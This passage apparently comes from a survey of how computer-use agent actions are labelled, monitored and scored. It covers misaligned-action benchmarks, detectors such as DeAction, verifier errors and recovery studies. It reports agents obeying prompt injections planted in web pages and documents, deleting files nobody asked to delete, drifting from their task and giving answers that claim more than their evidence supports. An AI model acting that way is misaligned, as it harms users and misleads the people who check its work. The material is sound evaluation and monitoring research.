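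Hindsight may have influenced the Print label, because the annotation tool showed the screen that followed each action. A detector has to decide before the action happens. *CORA* (2026) avoids this problem in Phone-Harm, a set of labelled phone steps, by giving annotators only the goal, the current screen and the proposed action. However, they may miss harm that becomes visible only afterwards.

### Collecting attacks and inserting mistakes

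To collect actions that follow injected instructions, Ning and colleagues ran agents on four existing benchmarks: RedTeamCUA, *OS-Harm*, DoomArena and RiOSWorld. The attacks appear on screen in web pages, pop-ups and documents. The team kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded, so that each contained misaligned actions.

This filter leaves out attacks that an agent began but couldn't finish. RedTeamCUA (Liao et al.) found that every agent tested attempted more attacks than it completed. Attempt rates reached 92.5%, while success rates reached 66.2% in tests that started at the injected text. An agent that tries to send a stranger a private file but can't work the upload form has still taken misaligned steps.

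Harmful mistakes without an attacker are rare in ordinary runs, so Ning and colleagues inserted them:

1. OpenAI's computer-use agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out ordinary tasks from OSWorld.
2. For each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one of 13 templates for an unintended subgoal, such as deleting a file, changing permissions or stopping a program. It adapted the template to the task and picked a step where an agent might plausibly go astray.
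3. An agent carried out the subgoal as a task of its own.
4. The team merged the essential actions into the original run at the chosen step. They then replayed everything from the start, so that later screens showed the consequences.
5. People checked that each run worked and looked realistic, and discarded those that didn't.

The deleted-video example in the table above comes from this procedure. The agent extracts the subtitles as requested, checks the new file, and then deletes the original video as if tidying up.

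One annotator removed the uninformative steps, then three others labelled each remaining step, and the majority vote decided its label. The benchmark has 558 trajectories and 2,264 labelled steps, of which 1,264 are aligned and 1,000 are misaligned. Of the misaligned steps, 562 follow malicious instructions, 210 cause unintended harm and 228 are irrelevant to the task.

Misaligned steps make up 44% of the benchmark, far more than in ordinary use. Selecting successful attacks and inserting mistakes raised this share, as did removing uninformative steps, which the guidelines would generally count as aligned.

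### Comparing detectors with a rule that flags everything

Ning and colleagues used the labels to test DeAction, their own detector. It first makes a quick check and approves actions that are clearly part of the task. For the rest, a model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the result, and compares it with the user's goal. The model reads a short written summary of each previous step instead of earlier screenshots.

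Two earlier methods, Task Shield and InferAct, had to be adapted to screenshots for comparison with DeAction. Task Shield breaks the task and the agent's actions into small instructions and compares the two sets. InferAct guesses what task the agent is doing and compares it with the real one.

A useful reference point is a detector that flags every step. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 1,000/2,264, or 44.2%, which gives:

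F1 = (2 × 0.442 × 1) / (0.442 + 1) = 61.3%

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every step | 44.2% | 100% | 61.3% |
| Task Shield, Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.6% | 69.0% | 58.4% |
| InferAct, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 56.0% | 70.1% | 62.3% |
| InferAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 96.0% | 64.3% |
| Task Shield, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3% | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 82.8% |

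Across four models, the two earlier methods had F1 scores between 58.4% and 66.9%, at most 5.6 points above what flagging every action would score, so an F1 above 60% is unimpressive on this benchmark. DeAction has a real lead, mostly because of its higher precision.

Among misaligned actions, DeAction caught 90% of those that followed malicious instructions, 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions. These figures imply an overall recall of about 81%, higher than the 76.8% in the table, so they seem to come from a different configuration.

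Categorizing misaligned steps was harder than detecting them. Of the misaligned steps that DeAction flagged and called harmful mistakes, only 41% belonged to that category. The categories depend partly on why the agent acted, which may not be visible on the screen. In step 6 of the invented run, the click and the leak would be the same whether the agent was obeying the stranger's message or had lost track of which Send button it had already pressed.

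### False alarms when misaligned steps are rare

A precision of 89.9% applies only where 44% of steps are misaligned. To estimate DeAction's precision elsewhere, we need its false-alarm rate, the share of aligned steps that it flags:

- At a recall of 76.8%, it finds 768 of the 1,000 misaligned steps.
- At a precision of 89.9%, those 768 are part of about 854 flags, so about 86 flags are wrong.
- There are 1,264 aligned steps, so the false-alarm rate is 86/1,264, or about 6.8%.

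If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, 10,000 steps would produce these results:

| Share of steps misaligned | Misaligned steps caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.2%, as in MisActBench | 3,392 | 381 | 90% |
| 10% | 768 | 614 | 56% |
| 1% | 77 | 676 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 682 | 1% |

If 1% of steps were misaligned, only about one flag in ten would be correct, and a 50-step task would average three or four false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

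The rate could be lower in ordinary use, where many steps are routine. Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction live on OSWorld tasks that contained no attacks, using the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, and it flagged 15.9% of steps. The same version's results on MisActBench imply a false-alarm rate of about 25%, so ordinary steps seem easier. But nobody labelled the live steps, so some of the flags may have been correct.

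How much a false alarm disrupts a task depends on how the system handles the flagged action. DeAction gives the agent feedback on why the action was flagged and prompts it for a different one, up to three times. With DeAction, success on the ordinary tasks went from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's agent, and from 39.0% to 39.6% for OpenCUA-72B. The figures without DeAction come from a public leaderboard instead of fresh runs, so these small differences are weak evidence of its effect. On 50 high-risk tasks from RedTeamCUA, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent, and from 32% to 2% for OpenCUA-72B.

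An agent can apparently handle many mistaken objections, though they slow it down somewhat. A person who had to answer each one would probably start approving them without reading them.

### What inserted mistakes can stand for

Most of MisActBench's 210 harmful mistakes come from the insertion procedure. Ning and colleagues found only 158 misaligned actions without an outside cause in the runs from existing benchmarks, and only about 26 of these were harmful. The other 184 or so harmful mistakes must therefore come from the runs with inserted subgoals.

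Ning and colleagues checked whether inserted mistakes are easier to detect by comparing recall on misaligned actions without an outside cause. DeAction caught 72.5% of those in the runs with inserted subgoals and 66.5% of those in the other runs. But harmful actions make up a larger share of the first group, and across the whole benchmark DeAction catches them more often than irrelevant ones. If recall depended only on the category of action, this difference would account for about half of the six-point gap. So the inserted mistakes don't look much easier to detect, although 26 naturally occurring harmful actions are too few to be sure.

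Inserted mistakes can test whether a detector recognises, say, a deletion the user didn't ask for, on a real screen partway through a real task. They don't measure how often agents make such mistakes, and they come about differently from accidents. The agent that supplied the inserted deletion was told to delete the file and did so competently. An agent that deletes a file by accident may have clicked the wrong row or misread a dialog, and its earlier steps may already look confused. The 13 templates also cover only files, system settings, programs and code, which leaves out mistakes such as sending a message to the wrong person or buying the wrong item.

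Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, used a related method and found that inserted actions don't always do what their designers intended. They interrupted agents partway through OSWorld tasks and had a model invent a different task that could start from the same screen, then propose the next step towards it. Human annotators labelled each proposed step as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When the model was asked to invent an unsafe task, they labelled 88 of its 105 steps unsafe and the other 17 unrelated. When it was asked only for a task that fitted the screen, they labelled 19 of 112 steps unsafe. People therefore still have to label each inserted action.

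The same benchmark includes 45 tasks designed to bring out an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan altered the files or settings in each task so that a tempting shortcut would do damage, but left the instruction unchanged and a safe route open. The agent completed all 45 tasks, but 17 of them unsafely. The best detector they tested was right on 79.9% of all the labelled actions, but did substantially worse on those from the altered tasks. When it supervised the agent live, unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe completions did not increase. This suggests scores on inserted mistakes can overstate how well a detector will handle an agent's own.

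### Labels for risk and for asking the user

Some datasets leave out the user's instruction and label only how much harm an action could do. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had annotators explore 193 websites and label the risk of 4,939 actions as SAFE, LOW or HIGH. Typing a review without submitting it is SAFE, putting an item in a shopping cart is LOW, and posting the review or sending an email is HIGH.

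Both clicks on Send in the invented run would be labelled HIGH risk, although the user asked for only one of them. A risk label therefore can't show whether the user authorised an action, but it can show when an agent should stop for confirmation. Annotators can also label a button once, without knowing which tasks will involve it.

The general-purpose models Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 chose the right level less than 60% of the time on average. A small model they trained on the dataset reached 80%. A common mistake was to treat every step of a serious process as risky. In a passport application, for example, models marked filling in a field as HIGH, although nothing happens until the agent clicks Submit.

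VeriOS-Bench labels when an agent should consult the user. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites. About 60% show a situation in which the agent should ask before acting: something has gone wrong on the device, the action is sensitive, the instruction lacks information, or several options fit the instruction. Each of these screens comes with a suitable question, the user's answer and the reference action that follows. Wu, Qu and colleagues call these screens "untrustworthy", a broader use of the word than in content trust labels because it includes problems such as a lost connection, where no outsider wrote anything.

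The existing agents that Wu and colleagues tested identified the type of situation on 47% to 61% of the screens. An agent that never noticed a problem would have been right about 40% of the time. The tested agents did worst when information was missing or several options fitted, taking the right action on at most 24% of those screens. A 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained to ask questions identified 80% of situations. It took the right action on 71% of the missing-information screens, but the published percentages suggest that the test had only 14 of these.

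The sharing panel has two entries for Priya Nair, so an annotator following this scheme might well want the agent to ask which one the user meant. Neither the "aligned" nor the "misaligned" label covers asking the user.

The schemes can also conflict. In an example from *VeriOS*, a pop-up covers the screen, the agent asks what to do, the user answers "Click 'CLOSE'", and the reference action is to click it. DeAction's instructions count even an attempt to close a random advert as a departure from the task. The cases differ because the user in *VeriOS* told the agent to click, but the two schemes would still train an agent to handle pop-ups differently.

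### Labelling when to intervene

A monitor has to step in before the damage is done, so some datasets also mark when it should. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if carried out. An action that only looks suspicious does not qualify. If the record doesn't show clearly where the hazard began, the trajectory keeps its overall label but doesn't count towards timing scores.

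*StepSafe* (2026) divides a harmful run into stages. GPT-5.6 Luna reads the whole trajectory and finds the first visible sign of trouble, the agent's first unacceptable action, and the last action that someone could still have prevented. The labels are CONTINUE before the first sign, ASK from there to the first unacceptable action, and STOP from that action to the last preventable one. Because the labeller has the whole trajectory, it may find a warning sign in a step that would look innocent to a monitor during the run.

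*MobileGrail* (2026) starts with a written statement of what the user has authorised, which stays fixed for the whole run. Annotators then separately label the actions that take effect without authorisation and the earliest step at which a monitor could identify the problem and suggest a correction. A monitor loses no marks for flagging an earlier action that could reasonably count as already carrying out the unauthorised operation, but it must still intervene when the operation takes effect.

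He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, argue that an agent can drift away from its task even though each step looks reasonable after the one before. They label the onset of drift as the first step at which the agent takes on a role or goal the user didn't authorise, or relies on unsupported evidence. Of their 248 trajectories, 81 have onset labels. Only 24 of those are desktop tasks, and the other 57 involve financial documents or clinical records. The remaining trajectories are 80 ordinary runs and 87 that only appear to make progress or continue after the task is finished.

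To know where each deviation began, He and colleagues repeated an ordinary run up to a chosen step and then directed the agent to deviate. The exact step was still hard to recover. When GPT-5.4 labelled a sample without being given that step, its label matched 63% of the time and was within one step 84% of the time.

With the Qwen3.5-9B model, their monitor detected 23 of the 24 drifting desktop runs. The published timing figures imply that 15 of those alarms came after the drift began. A late alarm is still useful if the agent has started reading files it doesn't need, but it is too late if the drift began with sending an email. In the invented run, the drift starts with the click that sends the report to the stranger, so a monitor would have to flag that click itself.

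### Deriving the label from sources and regions

Action trust labels depend on human judgement, but software can trace some of the evidence behind them. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, do this for agents that call tools, such as a payment function with fields for the amount and recipient. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, makes three checks before each call:

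- The tool must be relevant to some part of the request. If the user wants to request $30 from a friend, a tool that sends money fails.
- Each value must be traceable to the request or to earlier results.
- The request must leave only one reasonable interpretation. If the user says to "handle" some requests, the agent shouldn't assume that this means paying overdue tickets.

On misaligned runs from one benchmark, these checks cut the error rate to 2.1%, from 44.3% with an ordinary model acting as judge. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

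Together with content trust labels, these checks suggest a rule for screens. The rule is an inference from this work, and She and colleagues tested only tool calls. An action would serve the user if it met three requirements:

- **Purpose:** the kind of action, such as sending or deleting, supports some part of the instruction.
- **Source:** any value that decides whom or what the action affects comes from the user, from trusted content, or from a source that the user told the agent to rely on.
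- **Target:** the click lands on the control that performs this action on the intended item.

Both clicks on Send in the invented run meet the purpose requirement, because the user asked the agent to send the report. Both are also on working buttons that belong to the file program. The click at step 5 passes because the address comes from the user's contact list, but the click at step 6 fails because the address comes from a stranger's message.

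The source requirement applies only to values that steer the action. Without this limit, the rule would forbid the shop owner's agent from copying a customer's review into a product description, even though the owner asked it to. The target requirement would catch the agent's click on another post's downvote button, which region labels alone miss.

Tracing sources would not replace human judgement, however. The agent that deleted the user's video took the file name from a trusted source, so only the purpose requirement rules out the deletion, and a person still has to decide whether deleting the video was part of the job. In MisActBench, 438 of the 1,000 misaligned steps did not involve an attacker, and checking sources would probably help little with most of those.

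Delegation also makes actions harder to label. In the example with ten terminal windows, the user told the agent that a document contained the information it needed to download a dataset, but an attacker had added the line about the terminals. The annotators marked the action as misaligned even though the agent was using the source the user had named. To apply the rule here, a labeller would have to know who could edit each part of the document, or recognise that no download needs ten terminals.

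Testing the rule would require content trust labels and action trust labels on the same steps. Reference actions and correctness labels would help separate unauthorised actions from ordinary mistakes. As of December 2026, no published dataset seems to combine even reference actions, correctness labels and content trust labels on the same steps. VeriOS-Bench comes fairly close. It gives each screen a reference action and a situation type, but it doesn't label separate regions or mark agents' actions as right or wrong. MisActBench labels agents' actions but has no reference actions or region labels. The screens that Seip and colleagues labelled by region have no agent actions attached.

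Researchers could add region labels to MisActBench's screens, but labelling them by hand would be slow. The expert who labelled web pages for Villa and colleagues needed about an hour per page. At that rate, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to label 2,264 screens. However, consecutive screens often share most of their content, so they could share labels.

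## What step labels show that a pass or fail score hides

An agent fails its task if it orders the wrong product, but also if it finds the right product and then meets a login wall at the checkout. A pass or fail score treats the two runs alike, although only the first agent made a mistake. Runs that pass can also contain mistakes, and *CUARewardBench* includes plainly bad actions from such runs.

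### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each run two labels. The process label rates how well the agent worked, given what the website allowed. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. For the paper's test set for judges, CUAVerifierBench, human annotators gave both labels to 246 web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent.

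The process label comes from a list of criteria for the task, each worth a number of points:

Process score = points earned / points available

The score includes only the criteria that apply. If the user asks for organic blueberries, with ordinary ones as a fallback, the criterion for ordinary blueberries doesn't apply when organic ones are in stock. A run is a process success if it scores at least 0.8.

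Agents lose points only for controllable failures, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one attempt. Uncontrollable failures, such as an out-of-stock item or a CAPTCHA (a test websites use to block automated visitors), don't affect the score.

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall stopped the purchase, and the agent reported it | Full credit | Failure |
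| The agent gave up after one failed search | Loses points | Failure |
| One website was blocked, but the agent got the right result from another | Credit | Success |
| The agent bought the product and a warranty nobody asked for | Loses some points | Failure |

An agent loses points only once for an early mistake. In one task, the agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, mark every step that builds on a mistake as wrong.

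To label more runs than people could read, Rosset and colleagues built a model judge, the Universal Verifier. It works in five stages:

1. It writes the criteria from the task alone, because a model that has seen the run tends to write criteria the agent can meet.
2. It rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the run with and without the screenshots, and looks into any differences, which may reveal claims the agent made up.
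4. It searches for side effects that the criteria did not anticipate.
5. It decides the outcome, then lists the failures and the steps where they occurred.

This judge passed GPT-5 on process in 63.5% of 597 runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, but on outcome in only 39.9%. WebTailBench's own judge passed 62.5% of the runs, almost the same share as passed on process, but its verdict differed from the process verdict in 28% of runs.

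The process score covers the whole run, so 63.5% is not the share of steps that were correct. Obstacles may not explain all of the 23.6-point gap, because a run can earn 80% of its process points and still fail on outcome due to one serious mistake.

Both percentages are probably too low. On 140 WebTailBench runs, the judge rejected 24% of those that people had passed on process and 32% of those they had passed on outcome, and it passed very few failures. If its error rates were the same on GPT-5's runs, the true figures would be about 83% for process and 58% for outcome, a similar gap. The published error rates also imply that people passed about 75% of the 140 runs on process and 58% on outcome, so there is a gap in the human labels too.

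Side effects need their own check because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user asked the agent to compare delivery options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. An unrequested change almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to how serious it is. The invented run, in which the agent also sent the sales report to a stranger, would therefore fail on outcome.

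An agent can also pass with an answer it never checked. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites and lists, for each task, what an agent must see on screen to justify its answer. Google's Gemini agent appeared to succeed on 83.2% of the tasks, but its screenshots fully supported the answer on only 48.6%. On another 21.8% it saw the required evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed, and on 12.7% it did not see the evidence at all. In one run, an agent recommended a Coursera course as suitable for beginners without leaving the site's landing page.

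A model made these judgements too. Three people reviewed 27 of the Gemini runs that it had marked as missing evidence, and all three agreed with the label on 25. The standard is strict, however, because a correct answer given from memory counts as unsupported.

Requiring evidence can change which agent looks better. On the 70 English tasks, Anthropic's agent appeared to succeed more often than OpenAI's (80.0% vs. 70.0%) but gave supported answers less often (35.7% vs. 51.4%). On the 150 Korean tasks, Anthropic's agent was well ahead on apparent success (74.0% vs. 56.7%) but only slightly ahead on supported answers (30.0% vs. 27.3%).

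### Fail verdicts that were wrong

Sometimes the checker fails a run even though the agent did the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures to find out how often this happens. Two models read each run, including the screenshots, and decided whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

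Of the 150 fail verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs the checker rejected a valid result, and in the other seven the task was impossible. Five more runs remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Valid result rejected | Impossible task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (web) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
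| VisualWebArena (web) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The causes differ between benchmarks. WebArena compares text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where they ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. One OSWorld task required the agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena checks database records, which may be more dependable, but zero errors in 24 runs is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

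The OSWorld runs came from a version whose checkers had already been extensively repaired. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block agents, and some instructions were vague. Some checkers rejected results that their writers had not considered. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, but the blank line between them could reasonably be double-spaced or not. The writers had marked another task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

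Dong and colleagues needed the full record of each run to find such errors. Without the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

The audit covered only failed runs, so it could not detect false passes, which make an agent's success rate too high. Rosset and colleagues found some evidence of false passes in AgentRewardBench, where they re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures. In one, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a picture of a mobile screenshot. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and only one expert reviewed it, but it shows that correcting only false fails could leave a success rate too high.

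### Where the failure began

For the 122 runs in which the agent had really failed, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| Kind of failure | Runs | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36 runs) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Returning to a plan that isn't working (20 runs) |
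| Carrying out an action | 17 | 13.9% | Clicking in the wrong place or on the wrong control (9 runs) |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% | |

In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent has no alternative plan, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't detect that its action had no effect. This distinction is hard to apply, and the two models' diagnoses agreed only moderately. Most of the audited runs came from AgentRewardBench, which used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents may have a different mix of failures.

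Faulty execution of actions also accounted for a minority of failures in a study of newer agents. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 184 desktop tasks take more than 60 steps on average, and most involve several applications. Annotators marked the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest action that the agent took while the task was still solvable and never undid. Misreading the screen accounted for 36.1% of root causes, stopping too early or running out of steps for 23.5%, poor planning for 21.2% and faulty execution for 19.1%.

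The first visible sign of trouble came a median of 17 steps after the root cause, and 60% of the mistakes surfaced only at the final step. In one run, an agent reviewing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real automatic payments at step 14 and made up charges instead. About 50 steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

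### Whether the agent notices and recovers

Researchers test whether agents can recover from a known mistake by replaying a run up to that mistake and letting an agent take over. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark called GUI-RobustEval from about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs. Experts located the root cause in each run and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. An agent then takes over immediately after the root cause, or one, three or five steps later. The benchmark has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error. All agents face the same cases, so their results are directly comparable.

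| Agent | Finishes the task, taking over at once | Finishes the task, taking over five steps later | Notices the mistake on taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, with Jedi-7B to locate clicks | 55.8% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 23.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The first two agents finish almost equally often when they take over immediately, but Qwen3-VL-Plus notices the mistake nearly twice as often. Noticing a mistake is not enough to finish the task. GPT 5.1 finishes more than twice as many tasks when a second model locates its clicks, but it notices mistakes at about the same rate either way.

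Hu and colleagues tested longer delays in OS-RecoveryEval, which has 2,250 takeover points up to 25 steps after the root cause. Each agent takes over from its own failed runs, so the stronger agents may face harder mistakes. Without a hint, the six agents noticed that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of takeovers. When takeovers began immediately after the root cause, GPT 5.5 took about nine steps on average to notice and EvoCUA-32B took about 42, counting only the runs in which they noticed.

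To find out what held the agents back, Hu and colleagues ran each takeover three times with different hints. Together, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 recovered in 18.0% of takeovers with no hint, 24.3% when told only that there had been a mistake, and 36.8% when also told where it was and what kind it was. Locating and identifying the mistake was therefore a bigger obstacle than knowing that one existed, but the agents still failed to recover in most runs even with the fullest hint.

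When a mistake had spread across several applications, the six agents returned to the application where it began in only 33% of runs without the location hint. In the rest, they worked only on its later effects. With the hint, they returned in 93% of runs. Only about one in ten of the runs where they returned succeeded, with or without the hint.

When agents took over a run 25 steps after the root cause, none recovered without a hint. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to the agents' memory, which holds only the 20 most recent screenshots and so no longer includes the mistake. But the published rates imply that agents recovered in only five of 247 cases when they took over at 20 steps, so the drop to zero is weak evidence of a sudden collapse.

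An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks can rise while its recovery rate stays the same. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on more successful runs, which raised its success rate on ordinary tasks from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training it on examples of recovery instead raised its ordinary success rate to 24.5% and its recovery rate to 10.3%.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested a narrower skill, returning the computer to its state before a mistake:

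1. They took successful runs and kept those whose actions worked again in three consecutive replays.
2. They replayed each run to a chosen step, then had the same model deliberately go off course, usually for a single step.
3. The agent had a limited number of steps in which to restore the earlier state.
4. Software then carried out the remaining actions of the original run. The recovery counted if these completed the task and the restored screen closely matched the original.

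Without an instruction to go back, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27% of cases when allowed up to two steps, but in only 6% when allowed up to ten. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 18% and 5%. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to recover on their own. But agents with more steps may have corrected the mistake and carried on with the task, which leaves the computer in a different state and so counts as a failure.

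Explicitly telling the agents to return to the earlier state raised their recovery rate by an average of 17.9 points, so they could recover more often than they did unprompted. Adding instructed recovery to complete runs had mixed effects on task success. The best version raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 39.4% to 44.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, but these two changes may just be variation between runs.

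### How much room the pass rate leaves

Pass rates on older benchmarks are now so high that they are little help in ranking the best agents. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, had a top score of 90.2% on 7 August 2026. The best single model without extra tools, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so a score near 90% from one run has a margin of error of about three points.

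Broken tasks also distort the comparison more as agents improve. If 2% of tasks were impossible, they would cause 4% of the failures of an agent that fails 50% of its tasks, but 20% of the failures of an agent that fails 10%.

OSWorld 2.0 leaves agents far more room to improve. Its tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and its partial score gives credit for completing part of a task. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task.

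The strict score is much lower because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task (AnotherWrapper, *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% on this measure as of 1 September 2026. According to Steel.dev, Simular's agent Sai had a partial score of 73.0% but completed 28.25% of tasks in full. Sai was about five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the partial score and about 13 behind on full completion. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic modified some tasks and grading for its run. Even so, a pass rate can still separate strong agents when the tasks are hard enough.

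### The case for judging by results

Users usually want the table booked or the file saved, and a careful attempt that ends at a login wall does neither. By the Universal Verifier's scores, at least 23.6% of GPT-5's WebTailBench runs succeeded on process but failed on outcome. A developer who chose agents by process score could end up with one that works carefully but completes few tasks.

A process score can also hide a mistake at the end. One CUAVerifierBench annotator reported initially giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct. In one search, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters and sorted the cars by price, but then chose one when a cheaper car was still on the list.

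Checking only the final state lets an agent find its own route. For example, someone labelling steps might have marked the first click towards the VS Code extension as wrong. Faulty checkers are mainly a reason to write better ones, and XLANG Lab mostly repaired the checkers rather than changing the tasks. Even the benchmarks by Hu et al. and Bu et al. count a recovery only if the agent finishes the task.

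A script can miss side effects such as a leaked report or an unwanted warranty, even though they are also results of the agent's work. Rosset and colleagues' outcome label includes them, which makes it a better headline measure than a narrow script or a process score. To find these side effects, a person or a model still has to examine what the agent did along the way.

Dong and colleagues also regard the success rate as the right headline figure, but they want benchmarks to publish a diagnosis with each failure. A simple program could flag the most common failure in their audit by looking for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. They have not tested such a program, and it would need to avoid flagging an agent that is only waiting for a page to load.

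## Why annotators disagree about which step was wrong

The diagnoses that Dong and colleagues want for failed runs are useful only if different annotators find the same mistake in the same run, and often they don't. Sometimes one annotator misses something on the screen. Annotators can also agree on everything that happened and still label the run differently because they follow different rules.

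### One run, two sets of labels

Suppose an agent again has to send the March sales report to Priya Nair. This time the Documents folder contains this year's and last year's reports under the same name, and only a date column tells them apart. The table shows the run's labels under two rules. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, a mistake carries forward to every step that depends on it. Rosset and colleagues ask whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point. They grade criteria for a whole task, so applying their rule to single steps extends it.

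| Step | Screen, and what the agent does | Mistakes carry forward | Each step judged on what the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home folder. Opens Downloads to look for the report. | Neutral | Reasonable |
| 2 | Downloads, without the report. Opens Documents. | Correct | Reasonable |
| 3 | Documents, with both reports. Selects last year's. | Wrong | Mistake |
| 4 | Last year's report selected. Clicks Share. | Wrong | Reasonable |
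| 5 | Sharing panel, showing the file's name but not its date. Clicks Send beside Priya's real address. | Wrong | Reasonable |
| 6 | Panel showing "Sent". Tells the user that the report has gone. | Wrong | Reasonable |

The agent's misreading of a date counts as four wrong steps under the rule that carries mistakes forward, and as one under the other rule. Carrying mistakes forward prevents an agent from getting credit for later steps that it performs well but that send the wrong file. However, it also counts a single mistake four times. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

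When annotators carry a mistake forward to the steps that depend on it, they also have to decide where that dependence ends. If the agent went on to archive Priya's original request, one annotator could call that a new subtask and another could call it a result of the same mistake.

### Exploring, wasting time or making a mistake

Opening Downloads at step 1 was a reasonable guess that didn't work out. Fan and colleagues have a neutral label for such steps, but they mark an agent wrong if it repeats a failed action without really changing its approach. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) similarly accepts the first unsuccessful search but counts every equivalent search after it as contributing to the failure.

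Under this rule, annotators would record 26 errors for the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen showed "No Results". An annotator looking for a single root cause would record one. Annotators would also need to agree on when a repeat is justified, since a second click makes sense if the page might still be loading.

Inefficiency causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent needs to select a date three years ago in a calendar and clicks the back arrow 36 times instead of typing the date. Ning and colleagues would label those clicks aligned despite the waste. But if the agent is limited to 50 steps, the clicks may be why it doesn't finish.

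The annotation guidelines in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of teams of agents, give mistakes priority over redundant steps when both occur. The automated method in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats waste as a possible cause of failure, so even a mistake that the agent fixed remains a candidate if fixing it took more than half the run. Wan and colleagues have their judge score exploration and redundancy for the whole run on separate scales from 0 to 100, so that one verdict doesn't have to cover everything.

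### Instructions with more than one meaning

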